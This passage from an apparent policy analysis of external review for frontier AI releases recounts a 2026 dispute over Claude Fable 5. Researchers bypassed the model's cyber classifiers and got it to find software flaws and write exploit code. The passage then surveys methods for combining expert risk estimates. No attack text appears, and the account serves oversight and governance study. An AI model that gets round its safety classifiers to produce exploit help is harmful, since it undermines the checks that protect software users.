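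Critics also doubt that there are enough qualified reviewers. METR's acceleration study took about 27 person-weeks and covered one kind of risk at one company. If each of the twelve companies with published safety policies needed four studies of that size every 110 days, one each on biology, cyberattacks, misalignment and automated research, the work would take more than 80 full-time specialists. METR could not supply them today. A government could easily pay for them, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Recruiting them would be harder, because AI companies want the same people.

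With more reviewers, secrets could also leak from more places. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A reviewer with employee-like access to several companies would be an attractive target for spies. Secrecy would also make the veto harder to check. If a reviewer blocked a model based on evidence that nobody could publish, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was sound.

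A government could use a veto for political ends. An administration could delay a model from a company it dislikes while approving a similar one from a friendlier rival. Basu described Amodei, for instance, as a "MAGA bogeyman". An administration could also approve every model if it cared most about staying ahead of other countries. A private evaluator is further from these pressures, but it has no democratic mandate and voters cannot remove it. Legislators could reduce the danger of political misuse by having an independent agency decide under published criteria, with a right of appeal to a court.

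Delay has drawbacks even when the reviewer is competent and fair. An eleven-week study would take 77 of the roughly 110 days between major models. During that time, defenders would lack a tool that might help them repair their software, while developers not subject to review could continue their work. Reviewers could save time by starting during training, but the model and its safeguards would keep changing while they worked. They would also need a way to exempt urgent repairs, or a company might have to wait for permission to fix a jailbreak.

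Some of these drawbacks would be smaller if outsiders could delay a launch but not forbid it. Anthropic could move its existing 30-day review ahead of the release and let an objection from the reviewer delay the release until the Long-Term Benefit Trust decided whether to proceed. A mistaken objection would then delay the release by weeks instead of preventing it, and the chief executive could no longer overrule a valid objection alone.

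## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5's safeguards

In June 2026, the US government stopped an AI deployment without a law written for the purpose. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to withdraw the model from every customer. Both sides accepted that researchers had got past one of Fable's safeguards, but they disagreed about whether this made the safeguards inadequate.

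### From release to suspension

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a successor. The same defenders got Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, and the public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards on. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. At launch, Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

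Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past the cyber safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon alerted officials on the evening of 11 June and that at least five other companies also called them. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but did not explain the threat.

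The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order, as Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected it to a separate worry that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos.

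The order's legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department had consistently held that remote access to software is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By the end of June, a customer had sued to overturn the order.

The two sides gave conflicting accounts of the calls on 12 June. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had given the company no details and that it had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic had told the government about the launch beforehand, and Axios' source said nobody objected.

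### What each side counted as enough

Anthropic said its safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model, and that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably out of reach for every developer. It aimed to limit what attackers could gain from narrow jailbreaks, make universal ones hard to find, and catch successful attacks through monitoring. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

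The government published no standard, and officials described at least three. In Lutnick's letter, the test was whether foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. Other officials told WIRED that Anthropic would have to ensure that nobody could circumvent the guardrails, according to a report quoted in thezvi's *AI #173*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. Probably no current model could meet the second standard, but a company could meet the third by reacting quickly.

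An administration official also told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. This partly answers Anthropic's warning about a halt to all releases, since a strict standard could apply to only the most dangerous models. But if the danger comes from abilities that only Mythos has, a bypass should count against the safeguards only as far as it could expose those abilities.

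### What the bypass yielded

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic reported the exploit code in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June. Anthropic's statement on the day of the order had mentioned only a few minor flaws that were already known.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a far less capable model than Fable. An attacker who obtained exactly what Amazon did would therefore have gained almost nothing from using Fable.

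Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and reached a similar view. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she described the results as ordinary defensive work that should never have led to export controls. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Her judgement carries weight because she had seen the evidence, but it would carry more if Anthropic had not chosen her.

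More than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government in a letter to lift the order. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they did not dispute that such models could write working exploits, but pointed out that other models could too. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of what the bypass could do.

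The comparison with weaker models leaves one important question open. The researchers used flaws that were already public or that someone had planted deliberately, and on such tasks weaker models can do almost as well as Mythos 5. Results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) show how much the gap depends on the task:

| Task, with safeguards off | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
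| Finding a flaw without clues and using it to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Steps completed towards full exploits of a browser's code engine | 78% | 40% |

Mythos 5 leads by less than six percentage points on known flaws and by 38 points on browser exploits. A test on easy flaws could therefore make the models look alike even if the same bypass would work on hard ones. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it reported no results from harder targets. The government could have strengthened its case by showing that the bypass worked on a harder target.

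### Whether safeguards can separate attack from defence

After Fable returned, Anthropic explained how its classifiers are meant to sort cyber requests. They block uses that mostly help attackers, such as writing ransomware, and work that helps both attackers and defenders but is very dangerous if misused, such as developing exploits. Anthropic classed finding flaws that other models can already find as lower risk, and fixing known flaws as benign. Fable still refused many low-risk and some benign requests because Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block more than they needed to, as a safety margin. In its view, Amazon's bypass got past this margin but did not give access to the dangerous uses.

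Anthropic concedes that for high-risk work, a professional differs from a criminal in who they are and whether they have permission. A classifier often cannot determine either from the request. Which requests to find flaws should be blocked also changes over time, because it depends on what other models can do. A request that Anthropic should block in June might be harmless by December if rivals' models have caught up.

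Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in Amazon's report without making the model worse at defence. Thezvi called a fix impossible unless Anthropic removed much of Fable's ability to write code. They were wrong that Anthropic could not block the reported technique, since its new classifier stopped it in more than 99% of cases. That result provides little evidence about techniques that nobody had reported.

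They were right that blocking it would interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, but did not say how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained of restricted coding help. Anthropic later changed what it blocked again, and the successor model, Fable 5.1, allows some discovery of vulnerabilities.

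Anthropic also proposed a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Amazon's bypass would probably belong at or near the bottom if Anthropic's account of the evidence is right.

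The scale measures marginal risk, so a government concerned with absolute risk might reject that rating. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak that enabled this would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it rates zero now that every scanner detects it. Even so, a shared scale would have let Anthropic and the government focus their June dispute on how much the bypass added to an attacker's abilities, which they could have investigated by running the test on harder targets.

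### The danger if the safeguards fail

The government's best argument rested on Anthropic's own judgment that Mythos-level abilities were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reasoned in *AISN #75* that if people could easily bypass those safeguards, Fable could pose a foreseeable national security risk large enough to justify intervention.

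The argument correctly shows how much depends on the safeguards, and a developer that has called a model dangerous cannot easily dismiss a report that its safeguards have failed. But the argument applies only if the bypass is easy and unlocks the dangerous abilities. Amazon's report supplied evidence of a bypass, but the public evidence suggests that the bypass did not unlock those abilities.

It also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's comparison with earlier models. SC Media reported that in one of Anthropic's automated tests, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Fable's safeguards thus failed about a tenth as often, but if each failure gave an attacker ten times as much dangerous help, the expected harm would be about the same. Most of the tasks in that test were simple, so it cannot establish how much help a failure would give. Better safeguards alone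 do not prove Anthropic's more important claim, that the safeguards made Fable's overall risk comparable to that of existing models.

Anthropic's written rules did not settle the question either. Its compliance framework has two levels of cyber risk, and the company placed Mythos 5 in the lower one. Anthropic said it added the extra safeguards voluntarily because the model had performed so strongly. The company and the government therefore had not agreed before the launch on a standard for judging whether the safeguards were sufficient.

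### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff began negotiating at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Three days later, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department required before it acted, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to remedy it.

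On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to make Mythos 5 available again to a list of approved organisations. He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government cared mainly about who could use the model, because it had approved the recipients.

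The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

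None of these conditions specifies how robust the safeguards must be. In his public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but did not say what level of risk would have been acceptable. The 99% figure was a result Anthropic reported, not a published target. Since the new classifier did not rule out other jailbreaks, the government evidently accepted guardrails that might still be broken. Anthropic regained permission by repairing the reported bypass and promising to cooperate.

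Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI, the department's own testing body, had tried both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders cannot easily check this because officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he named CAISI as the body that assesses models and said that other agencies had not reviewed the order. If CAISI had found a serious weakness before 12 June, the government could have greatly strengthened its case by publishing a summary that left out the method. If CAISI tested the safeguards only after that date, the department acted on a report that its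 own experts had not yet checked.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers therefore have a strong reason to consult the government before a launch, but they still do not know what their safeguards must achieve to avoid a similar order.

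## Structured methods for combining expert judgments

Even if the government had set a numerical limit on Fable's risk, someone would have had to estimate that risk, and people who read the same evidence often give very different estimates. Structured expert judgment is a set of procedures for collecting, testing and combining such estimates. It dates from large engineering studies of the 1970s, in which analysts had to estimate the probability of accidents too rare to count.

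Suppose a company may release a model only if the yearly chance of a severe misuse event is below 2%. Three reviewers read the same safety case. Ames puts the chance at 0.1%, Bello at 1% and Cho at 10%.

### Why reviewers disagree about the same file

The three may have different threat models, which can make their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred even if they agree about every step. Suppose they all think that attackers must get through three difficult steps, and that each step has a 10% chance of success in a given year. Ames treats the steps as independent and multiplies the three chances, which gives 0.1%. Bello thinks that attackers who manage the first step will also manage the second, so there are only two chances to multiply, which gives 1%. Cho thinks that a model good enough for one step is good enough for all of them, so the chance stays at 10%.

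Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current AI risk models make Ames's assumption, though it is rarely justified. For example, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

Reviewers may also interpret words differently. One might use "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 30%, which is a problem for the verbal ratings in Anthropic's Risk Reports. This is the easiest disagreement to fix, because a facilitator can ask for numbers and define the event, for example by setting the death toll that counts as "severe misuse".

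Reviewers who share an estimate can still want different limits, as Ruiz and Okafor did, because they differ in their tolerance for error. No method of combining probabilities can resolve that disagreement, so whoever sets the limit has to resolve it. A facilitator can at least keep it out of the estimates by asking each reviewer for a probability before asking whether they would release the model.

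Biologists who review risky research can disagree widely. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, gave 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students the same packets of four to eight pages about real projects whose results someone might misuse. The experts' assessments varied as much as the students' did. On two of the four projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the risk scale. On average, two experts who had read the same packet agreed on only 60% of the eight precautions they could recommend.

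The students also rated each project before and after working through questions adapted from the US government's guidance, and their average ratings barely moved, so a good form is evidently not enough. But real panels probably disagree somewhat less, because Greene and colleagues chose borderline projects, and their reviewers worked alone and could not ask the project teams for more information.

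### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, each expert first makes an estimate alone. A facilitator then shows everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates in one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and limits a senior person's ability to dominate. But experts may move towards the middle merely because the group's estimates are centred there.

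The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi with four stages:

1. Investigate. A facilitator explains the questions, and the experts study the evidence and make private estimates. For each quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then state how confident they are that the truth lies within their range.
2. Discuss. The experts see one another's anonymous estimates and talk through the reasons for the differences.
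3. Estimate. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. Aggregate. The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically.

Structured methods differ in whether they require experts to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues, used discussion to settle what terms meant but did not seek consensus, and it kept scores anonymous in both rounds. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, according to *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, participants discuss their estimates until they reach a consensus. Consensus gives a decision-maker one clear answer, but that answer can be the view of whoever was least willing to compromise.

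Early discussion can improve the questions as well as the answers. Experts consulted for *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, a study of African wildlife, criticised the draft species groups at the first briefing, and in many cases the organisers changed them. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the method in natural resource management. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces it to researchers who run trials on rare diseases.

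For Ames, Bello and Cho, the discussion would probably be more useful than the final average, because it would reveal that they disagree about whether novices who succeed at one of the three steps are more likely to succeed at the others. The company could investigate that by giving the same novices all three tasks.

### How the choice of average decides the result

If the reviewers still disagree after two rounds, someone has to combine their numbers.

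| Formula | Combined estimate | Below the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.7% | No |
| Median | 1% | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 1% | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | 0.27% | Yes |

The arithmetic mean of 0.1%, 1% and 10% is 3.7%. It is the right answer for someone who believes that one of the reviewers is correct but has no idea which. The geometric mean is 1%, because it treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as equal to the step from 1% to 10%. Its supporters like that a suitably scaled version is "externally Bayesian", meaning that if all the reviewers learn the same new fact, it makes no difference whether they update their estimates before or after combining them.

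Colson and Cooke (2017) show in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* how far formulas for averaging experts' probabilities can diverge. For estimates of 1% and 99%, the arithmetic mean is 50%, the geometric mean about 10% and the harmonic mean about 2%. The arithmetic mean is more suitable for a limit on expected harm, because a one in three chance that Cho is right contributes 3.3 percentage points of risk by itself, even if Ames and Bello agree with each other.

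The formula also determines which reviewer can sway the result. If Ames wanted the launch to go ahead and changed 0.1% to 0.001%, the geometric mean would fall from 1% to 0.2%, but the arithmetic mean would hardly move. If Cho wanted to stop it and changed 10% to 50%, the arithmetic mean would jump to 17%, but the geometric mean would rise only to 1.7%. The median would not change in either case, even if the reviewer had a good reason for the new estimate. A company should therefore choose its formula before it sees the estimates.

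Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can also produce a range that no expert believes. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) give the example of one expert who is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, whereas averaging the probabilities gives a wide range that covers both views. Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of 33 studies, averaging the ends produced ranges too inaccurate to attribute to chance.

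### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Before estimating the unknown quantity, each expert answers questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

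These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in the respective bins. Call these expected shares *p*<sub>k</sub> and the actual shares *s*<sub>k</sub>. For *N* questions, the calibration score is:

*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* Σ *s*<sub>k</sub> ln(*s*<sub>k</sub>/*p*<sub>k</sub>))

Here χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

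An expert could score well by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*<sub>k</sub> is the share of that interval that a bin covers, the information score is the average over all questions of:

Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> ln(*p*<sub>k</sub>/*r*<sub>k</sub>)

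An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, where *C* is the calibration score and *I* is the information score. Experts whose *C* is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined judgement the best score on the test questions.

Suppose that Ames, Bello and Cho each answer ten questions with 90% ranges. A well-calibrated expert would expect one of the ten true answers to fall outside these ranges. Suppose also that each reviewer's misses are split equally between the high and low ends. Ames's ranges cover a tenth of the interval, Bello's cover half and Cho's cover a quarter.

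| Reviewer | Estimate | Misses | Calibration | Information | Weight before any cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 0.1% | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 1% |
| Bello | 1% | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Cho | 10% | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 24% |

The weighted estimate is 3.1%, so the release fails. If the best cut-off turned out to be above 0.10, Bello would get all the weight, and the release would pass at 1%. If Bello had missed one more question, Bello's calibration score would drop from 0.83 to 0.31, and the estimate without a cut-off would rise to 5%. Weighting replaces an arbitrary choice of formula with a test, but with only ten questions, the result is very sensitive to each answer.

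### Whether performance weights work

In an early comparison, Cooke and Louis Goossens found that the model outperformed equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But the comparison favored the model because, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, they scored both methods by the model's own measure, on the same questions used to set the weights.

Colson and Cooke ran a harder test on 33 newer studies, setting the weights with 80% of the questions and scoring the result on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

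The gain from performance weights came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, performance weights were less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Someone who mainly wants an informative estimate should accept that trade, but a reader more worried about overlooking a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

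Robert Clemen, an early critic, tested performance weights by removing one question at a time and using the others to predict it. Performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is unfair. Suppose a coin lands heads and tails equally often, and two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%. The experts deserve equal weight, but if the tester removes one tail, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The objection is sound, but it also shows how easily one question can move the weights.

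In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues found that eight experts received weight on at least one split of the questions. Seven of those eight received anywhere from none to all of the weight, depending on which questions the analysts used. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the general method but not any particular set of weights.

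Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are due to luck, by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are better than others at judging uncertainty, although the researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

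Cooke took part in most of this research, so comparisons by others are useful. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested a rival Bayesian method on the 45 older studies. The method had a 99.9% probability of outperforming equal weights, but only a 66% probability of outperforming Cooke's model. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a simpler objection from Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, that the weights are uncertain and equal weighting avoids this problem.

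A newer criticism, which may matter more for AI, is that the calibration formula treats the test questions as independent when their answers often have a common cause. If twenty questions all concern AI benchmark scores and progress suddenly speeds up, an expert can miss most of them because of one surprise. In simulations reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should reject 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 related questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent questions.

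### The SSHAC process

Nuclear regulators use a different method to estimate earthquake hazard. In the 1980s, two large studies of nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States reached significantly different results, and the experts within each study also disagreed. In response, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) produced a procedure in 1997 that is now named after it. The current guidance is the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

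The aim is to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". In other words, the result should include the best estimate, the bulk of plausible values around it, and the outlying values that a competent specialist could still defend. An intensive study proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The sponsor appoints a team to evaluate the evidence and a separate panel to review the team's work from start to finish.
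2. At the first workshop, the team identifies the issues that matter most and the data available.
3. At the second, specialists present competing models and methods.
4. The team builds a logic tree, in which each branch is a defensible model and carries a weight.
5. At the third workshop, the team examines preliminary results to see which branches affect the hazard most.
6. The team documents its reasoning in enough detail for others to reproduce the calculation. The review panel confirms in a closure letter that the team considered the relevant views without bias.

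For the three reviewers, the branches would be their assumptions about whether the attackers' steps are correlated. The team might give Ames's assumption a weight of 30%, Bello's 50% and Cho's 20%. The average yearly risk would be 2.5%, but the company would also learn of a 20% chance that the risk is 10%. It would then have to decide whether its limit applies to the average or to the upper end of the range.

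SSHAC requires a panel to take Cho's model seriously even if most members think it is wrong. But the weights are still judgements, and nobody scores the team on test questions. A careful team and its reviewers could all share a mistake common in their field.

The process has four levels, which increase in complexity and cost. After the Fukushima disaster, American reactor operators used the third level to re-evaluate their earthquake hazards. Major AI models arrive about 110 days apart, so a company could not easily repeat such a study for each one. The commission's rules for updating suggest a cheaper approach, in which a small study first checks whether new information changes an existing estimate. If only one component has changed, the team revises only that component. For example, a company could keep its model of attackers and revise the branch on how much a new AI model helps them.

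### Expert forecasts of what safeguards achieve

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate the effect of AI safeguards. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have a record of accurately predicting world events. It asked them to estimate the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

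| Scenario | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards and screening removed 0.85 of the 0.95 points that AI had added, or almost 90%. This is encouraging, but an AI company could not cite it as evidence for its own filters, because the package combined measures against jailbreaks with closed model weights and a legal requirement that DNA suppliers check their customers and orders. The experts also had to assume that companies had put the anti-jailbreak measures in place, so the result does not show how well any particular classifier works.

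Most of the experts expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A panel asked about safeguards for "future" models may therefore be describing models that already exist.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared similar forecasts with the results of an experiment. In a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025. Before the trial, 77 forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

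| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, though the groups were small and most differences between them were not statistically significant. We can also learn little from the trial about the much stronger models of late 2026. The main lesson for pooling is that we can't correct expert estimates simply by shifting them up or down, because their errors have no consistent direction. Experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory.

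The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. In the first, the median expert said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. The second survey took place after o3 had done so, yet its median forecast for a similar disaster in 2028 was 0.3%. The surveys used different panels and slightly different definitions, but the gap suggests that experts' forecasts conditional on an event may not match their forecasts after it happens. Conditional forecasts about safeguards could have the same weakness.

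### Expert estimates in models of AI cyber risk

Researchers have also used IDEA to estimate how AI affects the risk of cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks an attack into factors, such as how many groups try it and how often they succeed, and links each factor to a benchmark. Experts then estimate the factor's value if AI could complete progressively harder tasks from that benchmark. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked one benchmark to one factor.

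With a lookup table, a company could find the experts' estimate for a new model's score without convening the panel again, but making the table takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a ransomware scenario with ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert must give 50 estimates, with a range and a rationale for each. With at least two rounds, this takes weeks or months. The table also stops being useful once models can do the hardest task on the benchmark, and Astra scored 100% on a public test of cyberattacks.

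Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, who doubted that adding detail to a model is worthwhile when the evidence is poor. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs of factors that might be correlated, and experts would have to estimate those correlations too. The specialists favoured building several simpler models and comparing them. Two models might disagree about the total damage but agree that identity checks reduce it more than stricter filters do. That agreement would help a company choose between safeguards, but it would not show whether the remaining risk was below a limit such as 2%.

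Few people understand both AI and weapons or cyberattacks, so researchers are trying language models as panellists. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating such panels. It cites earlier work in which AI ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with human ratings and tended to be too positive. Jackson and colleagues consider more recent results promising because some AI estimates closely track those of human experts. They also warn of circularity, which is also a weakness of Claude's review of Anthropic's Risk Report.

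Panels of AI models are cheap enough to rerun for every release, and they could suggest threats that people missed. But a panel's close agreement with human experts is weak evidence of accuracy when those experts disagree with each other or have been wrong. A company should also not count twenty copies of one model as twenty independent opinions.

### Where pooling fails

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, and building one would take a very long time. If the yearly risk stayed constant for ten years, the chance of seeing no severe event would be 99% on Ames's estimate, 90% on Bello's and 35% on Cho's. Someone who weighted all three equally at the start should still give Cho about 16% of the weight after ten years without a severe event. In practice, the models and safeguards would change many times in that period, so the forecasters could not be tested this way.

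Cooke's test questions are meant to fill the gap, but skill at answering them may not carry over. A reviewer who is excellent at predicting how long red-teamers need to find a jailbreak may be poor at predicting how many terrorists will look for one. Parry and colleagues found that the forecasters who best predicted the Active Site results had only slightly different views of the overall danger. These forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full group. Weighting by accuracy would therefore have shifted the estimate by much less than the spread of forecasts within the group, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%.

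The forecasters' estimates moved considerably closer together after they saw the trial results and one another's estimates. Some of this convergence was surely justified by what they had learned, but some may have been conformity, and the survey could not distinguish the two.

Averaging expert judgments also helps less when the experts rely on the same sources, because their errors tend to be correlated. If *n* experts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent experts. Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Cooke and colleagues cite research that found few strongly correlated errors in older studies, so the problem is not universal. It is more likely when every reviewer depends on one company's red-teaming report, as reviewers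 of AI safeguards often do.

Pooling estimates can also hide a minority view that is right. If nine reviewers put the risk at 0.1% and a tenth, who has noticed a route around the filters, puts it at 15%, the arithmetic mean is 1.6% and the release passes. The tenth reviewer's reason matters far more than the average, since the others could check it in an afternoon. A facilitator should therefore have the panel examine outliers before combining the estimates, and the company should keep the individual estimates and reasons alongside the result.

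A panel may include nobody who holds a minority view. In the study by Greene and colleagues, one expert in eight wanted to stop a project to produce the drug psilocybin in bacteria. If that proportion holds among experts generally, a random panel of five would have a 51% chance of including nobody who wanted to stop the project, and a panel of twenty would have a 7% chance.

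## How dissent is recorded at nuclear and drug regulators and at AI companies

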